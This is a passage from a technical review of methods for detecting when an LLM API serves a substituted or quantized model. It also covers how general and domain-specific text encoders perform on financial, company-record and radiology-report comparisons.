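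Gao and colleagues expected providers' changes to show up in the token frequencies. They tested this with five Llama and Mistral models. Each test used 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, with at most 50 tokens per completion. With ten completions per prompt from each source, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

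One comparison shows how much the kernel matters. The table gives the power in percent with ten completions per prompt.

| Prompts and kernel | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Hamming | 100 | 93 | 79 |
| Wikipedia, exact match | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Programming tasks, Hamming | 99 | 100 | 32 |
| Programming tasks, exact match | 46 | 77 | 16 |

Exact match was useless on Wikipedia passages and did better on programming tasks, probably because short pieces of code are more likely to repeat word for word.

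Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that tolerates extra words. It uses *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. For Llama-3 8B, its power was only 14% to 16%, compared with 79% to 100% for the Hamming kernel. This may be because similarity under their kernel shrinks exponentially with distance. Two completions 20 edits apart have a similarity of about 0.000000002, so the kernel behaves almost like exact match.

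The Hamming test had little power to detect fp16, a format with 16 bits per weight instead of 32. Its power rose only slowly with more samples, while other tests eventually reached full power. Its power to detect 8-bit weights ranged from 100% for Llama-3.1 70B to 8% for Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. When Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned for a single pass on a small set of programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were still Wikipedia passages.

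### Model swaps and the 2024 audit

Commercial APIs usually return text rather than tokens, and different models split text into tokens differently. For model swaps and the audit, Gao and colleagues therefore compared completions character by character, which makes differences harder to detect. The test still detected swaps between model families 100% of the time. When Llama-3.1 8B was the model replaced, the test had 76% power to detect Llama-3 8B and 75% power to detect Llama-3.1 70B.

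A dishonest provider would reverse that last swap, selling the 70B model but serving the cheaper 8B one. An appendix gives a power of only 53% for that case. More completions per prompt should help. Going from 10 to 50 raised the power to detect an 8-bit quantized version of Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%.

In summer 2024, the team audited 31 *endpoints* (one model at one provider each) across four Llama models and nine providers. It accepted both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights as faithful, and flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from both.

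They flagged 11 of the 31, and eight of those belonged to Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity. By Hamming distance, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit on one set of prompts cost less than $1.

### Audits since 2024

A provider can make detection harder by changing the model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues tested a mixture with 20% of responses from an 8-bit model and 80% from the original, the Hamming test flagged it no more often than expected by chance.

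In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the trusted copy to score responses as well as generate them. For each prompt, they take one response from the API and 100 from the trusted copy. They score each response by how far down its words tend to fall in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, then rank the API's score among the other 100. If the models are the same, these ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest over many prompts.

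This test was usually better than the Hamming test at detecting 4-bit weights. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B.

Better queries can make responses very simple to compare. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie, so one token per response is enough. They report detecting subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of other methods that use only the output, and tried the method on 131 live endpoints.

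Other audits check whether a service has substituted an entirely different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with LLMmap, a tool that sends selected queries and finds the known model whose answers are nearest. For 11 endpoints, the nearest model was not the advertised one. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

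Zhang and colleagues also tested both methods on endpoints they ran themselves. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the Hamming test missed 18.7% with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. But all three substitutions replaced one model with another, so these error rates do not apply to quantization. LLMmap needs a database of answers from known models, while the Hamming test needs answers only from the advertised model.

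### Whether a sentence encoder would detect quantization

Gao and colleagues did not try a sentence-encoder kernel. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of sentence-encoder and string kernels on quantized or watermarked models.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Their monitoring system sends an endpoint 800 short requests at regular intervals, encodes the responses and compares them with earlier ones using the energy distance. They do not name the encoder. When they replaced a 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B with an 8-bit one, the system raised an alarm at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

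So a sentence encoder can preserve the effect of quantization. But Leshin and colleagues give no detection rates, and they did not run a string test on the same responses. Their responses were also only a few tokens long, and answers that short often repeat. If an encoder gives each distinct answer its own vector, the test could detect changes in how often each answer occurs, much as exact match does.

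Cai and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders, including BERT and LLM2vec, to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing. By contrast, the Hamming test detected 8-bit weights in Llama-3 70B every time in simulations by Gao and colleagues.

The two teams used different prompts and may have quantized the models differently, but how they used the texts probably matters more. The classifiers judged one text at a time, while the Hamming test compared ten completions of the same prompt from each source. Quantization makes some continuations slightly more or less likely, and a single text cannot show such a small change.

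On longer completions, a general-purpose encoder would probably be less sensitive than the Hamming kernel, though it should still detect some differences between models. This is an inference from how such encoders are trained, not a measured result. Rewording that preserves meaning should move the vectors only slightly, while differences in content between completions add noise.

A researcher could test this without querying any model. Gao and colleagues have released about a million completions, including some from quantized and watermarked models. The researcher could encode these and repeat the simulations.

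### When an honest provider fails the test

String tests can also react to differences that hardly any user would notice. Zhu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's API for Mistral-7B left out the space at the start of each response. The Hamming test flagged the endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored the space. The missing space had shifted every later character by one position, like the word "first" in the invented example.

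Hidden system prompts cause similar problems. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added each of three harmless system prompts to five small models: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The models' weights were unchanged, so if the aim is to check which model the provider is running, every alarm in these 15 cases is false.

| Test | False alarms out of 15 |
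|---|---|
| Hamming kernel | 10 |
| Rank test | 8 |
| MMD on vectors from E5, a general-purpose encoder | 3 |
| Choice of tools | 1 |

The encoder was much more tolerant than the string test, as one would expect if it mostly represents meaning. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many real substitutions the E5 test detected, so it may have avoided false alarms only because it rarely raises any alarm.

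These alarms are false only if the auditor wants to know which weights the provider is running. An auditor looking for hidden instructions, as in the system-prompt audits described earlier, would want the test to flag at least some of these prompts.

The last row of the table comes from a test that compares tool calls and ignores text. Many models now work as *agents*, which call software tools to do tasks such as sending an email or booking a meeting, and some APIs return only the call. Wang and colleagues give a model several tools that do the same job under different names, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". They shuffle the tools' order and record which one the model calls. They repeat this 50 times in each of 20 situations and compare how often the API and the trusted copy call each tool.

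The tool-choice test told apart all 630 pairs among 36 models, as did the Hamming and rank tests. It was less sensitive to quantization, accepting a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B that both text-based tests rejected. All three tests accepted the 8-bit versions of the two models tested. Tool choice is thus what Gao and colleagues call a coarse feature, so a test based on it is robust to changes in wording but can miss small changes to the weights.

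Another approach is to define in advance which differences are acceptable. For example, *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) combines a general-purpose encoder from Nomic with the energy distance, and allows for differences caused by rewording a query without changing its meaning.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for commercial APIs that allows for differences in temperature, system prompts and penalties on repeated words. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that at most 5% of simulated audits raise a false alarm under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With thresholds set this way, neither the Hamming test nor the rank test could detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

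Their own test measures how surprising each response is to the trusted copy. For a response with tokens t, the score is

z = Σ (surprise of t − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of the surprise)

The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch average about zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, which shift all the responses together. The auditor then counts the responses that score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a batch of 200 honest responses would contain about 0.3 of these on average. A response from another model can still score above 3, because it may contain words that the advertised model would hardly ever choose at that point in the text.

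With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the test detected the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and response length. False-alarm rates stayed below 7% at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. But the test completely missed one substitute, an older Qwen model on its developer's own platform, with long responses and the provider's default settings. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

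The team treats endpoints that use an 8-bit format as serving the promised model, whereas Gao and colleagues counted 8-bit weights as a change to detect. Before choosing a test, an auditor has to decide whether the provider's promise allows 8-bit formats, because neither a kernel nor an encoder can determine that.

### Whether the difference matters to users

A statistically detectable change may not affect the quality of the service. Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on 20 programming tasks. The distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in that difference.

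For Llama-3.1 8B, the test's results were only loosely related to how many tasks each version solved. The full-precision model solved 67%. The test flagged both Fireworks' version, which solved 68%, and Groq's, which solved 26%, but it accepted the 16-bit version as faithful even though that version solved only 39%. Gao and colleagues suggest that users examine the responses themselves when the distance is large.

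An endpoint can also pass identity tests and still perform badly. At one of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues studied, LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Hamming test found no difference from the official API on mathematics or science questions. Yet the endpoint scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official API. The Hamming test did detect a difference on two sets of harmful requests, so an audit's result can depend as much on the prompts as on the method of comparison. An audit of a model intended for medical questions should include such questions and grade the answers, as well as test whether their distribution has changed.

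## Financial and company text

None of the experiments described so far used a domain-specific encoder to compare language models. The evidence for using one comes mainly from benchmarks that test encoders on specialised text, and some of the most detailed results are in finance.

### How much general encoders lose on financial text

*Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (Tang and Yang, 2024) introduces FinMTEB, a financial counterpart to MTEB, a widely used general benchmark for encoders. FinMTEB has 64 datasets in English and Chinese, drawn from sources such as annual reports, news and consumer complaints. Both benchmarks cover seven kinds of task, including retrieval (finding the passage that answers a question), classification, clustering and semantic similarity (rating how close two sentences are in meaning). The table gives the average scores of seven general encoders, out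 of 100.

| Encoder | MTEB | FinMTEB | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | 8.58 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 | 59.98 | 7.18 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.75 | 1.88 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 58.95 | 5.28 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | 0.90 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | 4.75 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 | 54.31 | 2.22 |

Every encoder did worse on finance, by 4.4 points on average. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025), a second paper on the benchmark, gives finance averages about four points higher for bge-large and instructor-base, which would shrink their drops to about 1.2 and 0.7 points.

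A lower score does not prove that the encoders are unfamiliar with finance, because the financial texts may simply be harder. Their sentences average 26 tokens, compared with 18 in MTEB. Tang and Yang therefore measured the difficulty of each dataset in four ways:

- how often GPT-4o mini got its items wrong when they rewrote them as questions
- how unpredictable the words are (entropy)
- how many years of schooling a reader needs, according to a standard readability formula
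- how far apart grammatically linked words stand in a sentence

The datasets were sorted into low, medium and high difficulty for each measure. The encoders scored lower on finance than on general text at every level.

Tang and Yang also fitted a line relating score to difficulty for each benchmark. The general line predicts a higher score at a difficulty of zero, but no real text is that easy. It is more useful to compare the lines at 2.85 words, the average distance between linked words in the financial texts. At that distance, the published coefficients imply scores of about 0.46 for general text and 0.42 for finance, so some of the gap remains, but it is small. This assumes that the coefficients apply to distances in words. Tang and Yang describe rescaling the distances to between 0 and 1, but that would give impossibly high scores.

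Three of the four measures describe only the text, not the task. In one FinMTEB dataset, the task is to classify statements about monetary policy as "hawkish" (leaning towards higher interest rates) or "dovish" (leaning towards lower ones). This task may be harder than sorting everyday texts by topic, even for an encoder trained on a lot of financial text. A cleaner test compares two encoders that differ only in their financial training on the same datasets.

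### A finance-adapted encoder and its base model

Fin-E5 and its base model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, allow a comparison between a finance-specific encoder and a general-purpose one. Tang and Yang trained Fin-E5 on financial text that was mostly synthetic. Starting from expert-checked questions and answers, they had a language model describe someone who might use each text, such as a compliance officer at a bank. The model then wrote a question this person might ask and a passage that answers it. Hard negatives came from other financial passages. The dataset had 19,467 examples, and training took only 100 steps of 128 examples each.

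The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on the English datasets. "Word counts" is a baseline that represents each text by how often each word occurs. Voyage-3-large is a commercial general-purpose encoder.

| Task (number of datasets) | Word counts | e5-mistral | Fin-E5 | voyage-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity (2) | 0.485 | 0.380 | 0.434 | 0.415 |
| Retrieval (10) | 0.208 | 0.675 | 0.711 | 0.746 |
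| Classification (8) | 0.470 | 0.645 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Clustering (6) | 0.255 | 0.578 | 0.565 | 0.594 |
| Reranking search results (3) | 0.763 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Pair classification (3) | 0.714 | 0.739 | 0.801 | 0.652 |
| Summarisation (3) | 0.258 | 0.528 | 0.480 | 0.648 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.648 | 0.677 | 0.677 |

Financial training raised Fin-E5's average score by 0.029 over its base model. Most of the gain came from classification, where half the datasets are about sentiment. Only the gains in classification (p = 0.02) and retrieval (p = 0.049) were statistically significant. The retrieval result is weak evidence, because with seven independent tests there is a 30% chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck. Fin-E5 did slightly worse on clustering and summarisation, though not significantly.

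Voyage-3-large, which is not a finance model, had the same average as Fin-E5 and did better on four of the seven tasks. On the Chinese datasets, a general Qwen encoder also beat Fin-E5, 0.648 to 0.636. So financial training improved a given encoder, but switching to a stronger general encoder helped about as much, except on classification and pair classification.

More training data may bring larger gains. *Adaptation of Embedding Models to Financial Filings via LLM Distillation* (2025) cites earlier work in which an encoder trained on 14.3 million pairs of financial questions and passages ranked the right passage first 62.8% of the time, compared with 39.2% for OpenAI's best general encoder.

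An encoder needs training in comparing texts as well as training on text from the field. FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, averaged 0.42 on the English datasets. This was better than BERT's 0.34 but worse than word counts, and far below the 0.59 of instructor-base, a general sentence encoder of the same size. *Transaction Foundation Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Financial Transaction Data* (2026) notes that models like FinBERT were built to classify sentiment and that people typically turn them into encoders afterwards by averaging their token vectors.

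Word counts beat every neural encoder on the two English semantic similarity datasets, both of which come from company annual reports. Tang and Yang suggest that exact matches between terms are a good guide to similarity in such standardised text. The result is fragile, since there are only two datasets and the differences between encoders were not significant (p = 0.10). On the Chinese similarity datasets, word counts scored 0.20, compared with 0.58 for the best encoder. Still, annual reports resemble different models' answers to the same question in that much of the wording is shared and a few changed words can change the meaning.

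### Teaching an encoder to tell companies apart

*Entity resolution*, deciding whether two records describe the same company or person, depends on such small changes. "Ltd" and "Limited" mean the same thing, but a different city may mean a different firm. In *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026) tested two general encoders on this task before and after training them for it.

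Each test item has an original record, a matching record with harmless changes and a non-matching record that looks similar. In one example, the original describes a French company in Nîmes. The matching record reorders the parts of the address, and the non-matching one replaces Nîmes with Paris. Before this training, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave the matching record a cosine similarity of 0.987 to the original and the non-matching one 0.989, so the wrong record was slightly closer. After it, the similarities were 0.995 and 0.659.

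The team invented 613 companies and people for training and wrote ten triplets for each, 6,130 in total. They tested the encoders on 2,000 triplets about 200 others. The table gives the percentage of test triplets in which the matching record's similarity exceeded the non-matching record's by at least the stated margin.

| Encoder | Margin 0.10 | Margin 0.20 | Margin 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Base, before training | 60.85 | 41.85 | 15.25 |
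| BGE Base, after training | 98.60 | 96.85 | 92.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, before training | 64.25 | 49.35 | 37.85 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, after training | 93.10 | 88.95 | 83.10 |

The large improvement at 0.30 may partly reflect the training loss, which used the same margin and so pushed the encoders towards the gap that the strictest test requires.

A fixed margin is also a poor way to compare untrained encoders, because whether an encoder reaches it depends on how widely its similarities spread. In the ten published examples for BGE Base, even the non-matching records had similarities of 0.88 to 0.93. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so none of these examples could reach a margin of 0.30, yet BGE ranked the matching record first every time. MiniLM ranked it first in only five of its own ten examples. The examples are hand-picked and differ between the two encoders, so they cannot show which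 is better. Narayana and colleagues do not report how often each encoder ranked the matching record first across the whole test set, which would have been more informative.

The synthetic data may have made the task too easy. In all five BGE examples about companies, the non-matching address contains "Central District", and the matching record misspells "Society" as "Socety". Several non-matching records for people give the address as "Different City, Different Region". An encoder could learn these quirks instead of how to compare addresses. Testing on companies and people that were not used for training would not reveal this, because the same process generated both sets. Real company records would be a better test.

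The examples also show how much the triplets depend on whoever labels them. In one, "Socety" counts as a harmless typo, but in another, "Cenuay" and "Cenquay" count as different companies even though they share an address. Most people would probably call both typos.

### Separating models does not require correct similarities

These benchmarks all score an encoder by how well it agrees with labels, mostly on text written by people or invented for the benchmark. To compare models, an encoder only has to separate their answers well enough for the available data to show a difference, and it can do this even if it captures the meaning of the text poorly.

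Suppose a researcher asks two models how a small firm should deal with customers who pay late. The first usually recommends "factoring", which in finance means selling unpaid invoices to another company. The second recommends shorter payment terms and interest on late payments. A general encoder might associate "factoring" with mathematics and place the first model's answers too far from other texts about unpaid invoices. The encoder would then score lower on a financial retrieval benchmark, but it would separate the two models very well, perhaps better than an encoder that represented the term correctly, so it is good enough for testing whether the models differ.

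It could mislead when the difference that matters is a single word. Suppose three models summarise the same company report:

- Model A: "Quarterly earnings rose 12% from a year earlier."
- Model B: "Quarterly earnings fell 12% from a year earlier."
- Model C: "Compared with the same quarter last year, earnings were up 12%."

A and C agree, and B has the sign wrong. But a general encoder may well place A nearer to B than to C. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a real example using a long sentence about research grants. In the SONAR encoder, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. If A's answer had a similarity of 0.98 to B's and 0.96 to C's, the Euclidean distances would be 0.20 and 0.28. A map of the models would then place A closer to B, which reverses the result,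 than to C.

More questions of this kind would not correct the map, because the error is not random. The encoder can still detect that A and B differ. If each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, any distance above zero between their answers shows a difference. But the size of that distance is a misleading measure of how much the difference matters. The problem may be worse for longer answers, since *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that negated sentences become harder to distinguish from lightly edited ones as sentences get longer.

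The size of an earnings change can be as hard to detect as its direction, depending on how the number is written. In the test by Deng and colleagues, Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed the right answer nearer to the question 70% of the time for percentages such as 8%, but only 53% of the time for figures such as 3,035.

### Reading the direction of a change from the vectors

A trained classifier may be able to recover the sign even when distances barely reflect it. In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, Moghadasi (2026) tested eleven encoders on positive and negative sentences from film reviews. On average, two sentences with the same sentiment had a cosine similarity only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than two with opposite sentiments. Yet a linear classifier trained on the vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-4B identified the sentiment correctly 91.3% of the time. The direction that separates positive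 from negative sentences accounted for about 4% of the variation in those vectors, so it had little effect on distances.

The readout can also change which encoder looks best. With a classifier, E5-large was slightly worse than Qwen3-Embedding-4B (89.7% against 91.3%). But it was clearly better when Moghadasi ranked sentences by cosine similarity and scored how highly those with the same sentiment ranked (72 against 64 out of 100).

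Moghadasi then trained a small network on 4,000 labelled sentences to convert the existing vectors into new ones that emphasise sentiment. This raised the Qwen encoder's ranking score from 64 to 90. But the new vectors were much worse at representing general similarity of meaning. Their correlation with human ratings fell by about 0.4.

A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may not work well on earnings reports. Sentiment also doesn't show whether something rose or fell, since rising costs are bad news and rising profits are good news. To capture direction, a researcher would need to label financial sentences by what rose or fell and train a classifier on them. For short factual answers, it would be simpler to extract the direction and the figure and compare them directly.

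Even if an encoder perfectly captured whether earnings rose or fell, averaging its vectors could hide differences between models. Suppose a researcher asks two models about ten companies, five with rising earnings and five with falling earnings. One model answers correctly and the other reverses every answer. Both report five rises and five falls, so averaging each model's vectors over all ten questions, as Rane did to identify training subjects, largely cancels out the difference. Comparing the models question by question, as DKPS does, preserves it.

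Financial training might make distances between vectors better reflect direction, such as whether a price rose or fell. The closest evidence is FinMTEB's pair classification task, which tests whether an encoder's vectors show that two news headlines have the same label. Judging by their names, two of the three English datasets are about prices going up or down. The finance-trained Fin-E5 scored 0.801 and its base model scored 0.739, but with only three datasets, this gain was not statistically significant. Eight of the eleven general sentence encoders scored lower than a word-count baseline.

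### What a benchmark rank can tell a researcher

A general benchmark seems to give some indication of how an encoder will do on financial benchmarks. The overall averages of the seven encoders rank in a similar order on MTEB and FinMTEB, with a correlation of 0.75. Tang and Yang argue that an encoder's rank on MTEB is a poor guide to its rank on FinMTEB, because the correlation between the two rankings was not significant for any task. But their p-values match a sample of only five encoders, and with five, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.9 to be significant.

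Neither benchmark measures how well an encoder separates language models. A direct test could use e5-mistral and Fin-E5, which differ only in Fin-E5's financial training. A researcher would put the same financial questions to two models with a known difference, such as a system prompt that favours one kind of investment, and encode the answers with each encoder. The better encoder for this purpose would detect the difference from fewer answers.

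## Medical text and radiology reports

One word can reverse the meaning of a medical report, just as replacing "rose" with "fell" did for company earnings. A *pneumothorax* is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. "No pneumothorax" and "small pneumothorax" share a topic and differ by one word, but a doctor who reads the second will want to monitor or treat the patient.

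Researchers have built many measures for comparing medical text, mostly to grade AI-written chest X-ray reports. These measures compare a *candidate* report from a model with a *reference*, a radiologist's report on the same image. Radiologists have counted the errors in hundreds of candidates, so researchers can check whether a measure reflects clinically important differences.

### Why a shared topic can hide a negation

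Suppose the reference reads "No pneumothorax." The candidate "Small pneumothorax" is wrong, while "No evidence of collapsed lung" is right but worded differently. The wrong candidate shares one of its two words with the reference, and the right one shares one of its five. A measure based on the proportion of shared words therefore gives the wrong candidate the higher score.

Encoders handle rewording better, but many handle negation badly, as SONAR did in the example about research grants. Most of the general encoders in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed a similar test. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to encoders learning what a word means from the words around it, because a statement and its negation tend to occur in similar contexts.

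The vectors do contain the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoders of models that match images to captions and found that adding "not" moved a vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction whatever the concept. Ordinary similarity made poor use of that direction, so these encoders are, in the terms used earlier, weak on negation but not blind to it. "No", the usual word in radiology reports, gave the weakest signal of the four phrasings compared.

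The difference between the two pneumothorax sentences is harder to detect in a full report. Suppose their vectors are 0.3 apart, and the vector of a ten-sentence report is roughly the average of its sentence vectors. Changing one sentence then moves the report's vector by only 0.03. If one model always writes "no" and another always writes "small", then by the earlier formula, with the same noise of 0.1, telling them apart takes 2 responses per model from the single sentences but 200 from full reports. Encoding each sentence separately avoids this averaging.

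### How three established measures work

*BERTScore* compares words rather than whole reports. It uses the token vectors of a general encoder such as BERT without pooling them, and pairs each token in the candidate with the most similar token in the reference. For a candidate with n tokens, the precision is

P = (1/n) × Σ max cos(c, r)

The sum is over the candidate's tokens c, and the maximum is over the reference's tokens r. The recall R is the same calculation with the candidate and reference swapped, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R).

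Suppose we compare "small pneumothorax" with "no pneumothorax", and the similarity is 0.9 between the two uses of "pneumothorax" and 0.6 between "small" and "no". The score is the average, 0.75. If the same phrases appear in 20-word reports whose other words match perfectly, the score rises to 0.975. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a 2026 review, warns that BERTScore may give high scores to plausible but incorrect statements.

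*CheXbert* is a version of BERT trained to label chest X-ray reports with 14 categories, such as pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). CheXbert similarity is the cosine between the vectors of two reports, but sources differ on which vectors are compared. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) describes each vector as 14 numbers that record which conditions the report mentions as present. The documentation of the main benchmark, discussed below, refers instead to the model's embeddings.

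With 14 numbers, the measure cannot detect differences that the labels don't cover. A small and a large pneumothorax get the same vector, as do a left and a right one. An invented pneumothorax changes the vector, but sometimes only slightly. If both reports contain the same four conditions and the candidate adds a pneumothorax, the cosine similarity is 4/√(4 × 5), or about 0.89. The model's embeddings may contain more detail, although the training only favors detail that helps predict the labels.

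The *RadGraph* model extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them, and marks each finding as present, absent or uncertain. RadGraph F1 measures how many of these items two reports share. For example, the reference might be "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion." and the candidate "Small pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion." Not counting relations, the reference has five items (pneumothorax, small, left, pleural, effusion) and the candidate has six, because "small" occurs twice. Four items match. "Pneumothorax" does not, because it is absent in one report and present in the other. The F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 6), or about 0.73.

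RadGraph F1 therefore detects the reversal, but it gives a missed "pneumothorax" no more weight than a missed "small". It also depends on correct extraction, and if it requires identical words, "collapsed lung" does not match "pneumothorax". A fourth measure, *RadCliQ*, combines BERTScore, CheXbert similarity, RadGraph F1 and BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. Its weights were fitted to predict the number of errors radiologists count in a report.

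### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

The best-known comparison with radiologists appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2023, and Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) released its data as the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. The dataset pairs each of 50 reference reports with four candidates, giving 200 pairs. Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in every candidate, in six categories such as false findings, omissions and wrong locations, and judged which errors were clinically significant.

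Studies of this kind usually report Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the measure and the radiologists put two candidates in the same order. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a τ of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of pairs. An unrelated measure would get 0.

RadCliQ was trained on part of the data, so the published comparison covers 40 held-out pairs. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues reproduce those figures and add their own measure, FineRadScore, which uses a language model to correct the candidate report line by line and rate the severity of each error.

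| Measure | Kendall's τ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.41 | 0.16–0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.51 | 0.27–0.67 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.53 | 0.36–0.69 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.54 | 0.33–0.72 |
| RadCliQ | 0.62 | 0.45–0.75 |
| FineRadScore with GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.52–0.84 |
| FineRadScore with Claude 3 Opus | 0.74 | 0.59–0.85 |

CheXbert and RadGraph scored only slightly higher than BERTScore, and the intervals overlap almost completely, so these data do not show that a radiology-specific measure is better than a general encoder. A summary from Harvard Medical School, *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, calls the metrics "good but not great" and says they did not reliably identify clinical errors.

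The choice of candidates may have made all the measures look better than they are. Yu and colleagues took the candidates from a large collection of radiologists' reports, not from model outputs. For each reference, they selected the report that scored highest on BLEU, and did the same for BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. They note that the dataset therefore consists of relatively good candidates and may not represent reports that differ greatly from the reference.

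*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used reports from three AI report generators. Board-certified radiologists counted the errors in 624 candidate reports, three for each of 208 references. Across all 624, the correlation with clinically significant errors was 0.03 for BERTScore and 0.01 for RadGraph F1, neither distinguishable from zero. For a score based on CheXbert's labels it was −0.07, so reports with higher scores had slightly more errors.

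### Report length and comparisons on the same image

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* that many measures do worse than a count of the findings in the two reports, which doesn't check whether any finding is correct. The table gives τ for total errors in the 624 RadEval candidates and in RadEvalX, a set of 100 model-written reports whose error counts two radiologists agreed on. GREEN and Jev are language-model judges, described below.

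| Measure | RadEvalX (100 pairs) | RadEval (624 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Number of findings | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| RadCliQ | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GREEN | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Jev, one question per finding | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Reports with more findings offer more opportunities for error, so radiologists' error counts tend to be higher for these reports. BERTScore and RadGraph F1 measure the proportion of matching content, which removes this effect of length. This difference partly explains their low correlations with the radiologists' counts.

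Xu and colleagues also compared candidates only with others for the same image. This holds the reference constant and is closer to comparing models, since the generators are all describing the same case. BERTScore's τ for clinically significant errors rose to 0.16, close to GREEN's 0.20, and BLEU's reached 0.15, with all three intervals excluding zero. In this comparison, a general encoder did about as well as a dedicated language-model judge, although none of the three metrics did well.

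In the same study, Xu and colleagues trained an encoder on radiology reports and used it in a version of BERTScore, which allows a fairly direct comparison with the usual encoder. Replacing the encoder made little difference. Over all candidates, τ was 0.08 with the radiology encoder and 0.03 with the usual one, with overlapping intervals. When they compared candidates for the same image in the reports' summary sections, the radiology version scored 0.21 and the usual one 0.23.

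CheXbert's labels were much more useful for detecting omissions. Among candidate reports for the same image, the label score had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of clinically significant omissions, compared with 0.25 for GREEN. The label score checks for a fixed list of conditions, so it is well suited to detecting when one is missing, but it cannot detect errors that leave the labels unchanged.

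### Language models as judges

Most recent measures use a language model to find errors. *GREEN* (2024) computes a score from the errors a model lists in a candidate. *CRIMSON* (2026) weights errors by severity, and its weighted error count agreed with radiologists better than its unweighted count on 50 ReXVal cases.

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, divide the work into three steps:

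1. A language model splits each report into single findings and rates how urgent each one is.
2. It pairs findings that concern the same body part and abnormality, even if one report affirms the finding and the other denies it.
3. Rules and the language model grade the differences within each pair. Findings without a partner are checked as possible omissions or unsupported claims.

RadMatch would pair "no pneumothorax" with "small pneumothorax" as findings with opposite status. Despite the shared wording, it would count the contradiction as one error and give it the urgency of the more serious finding.

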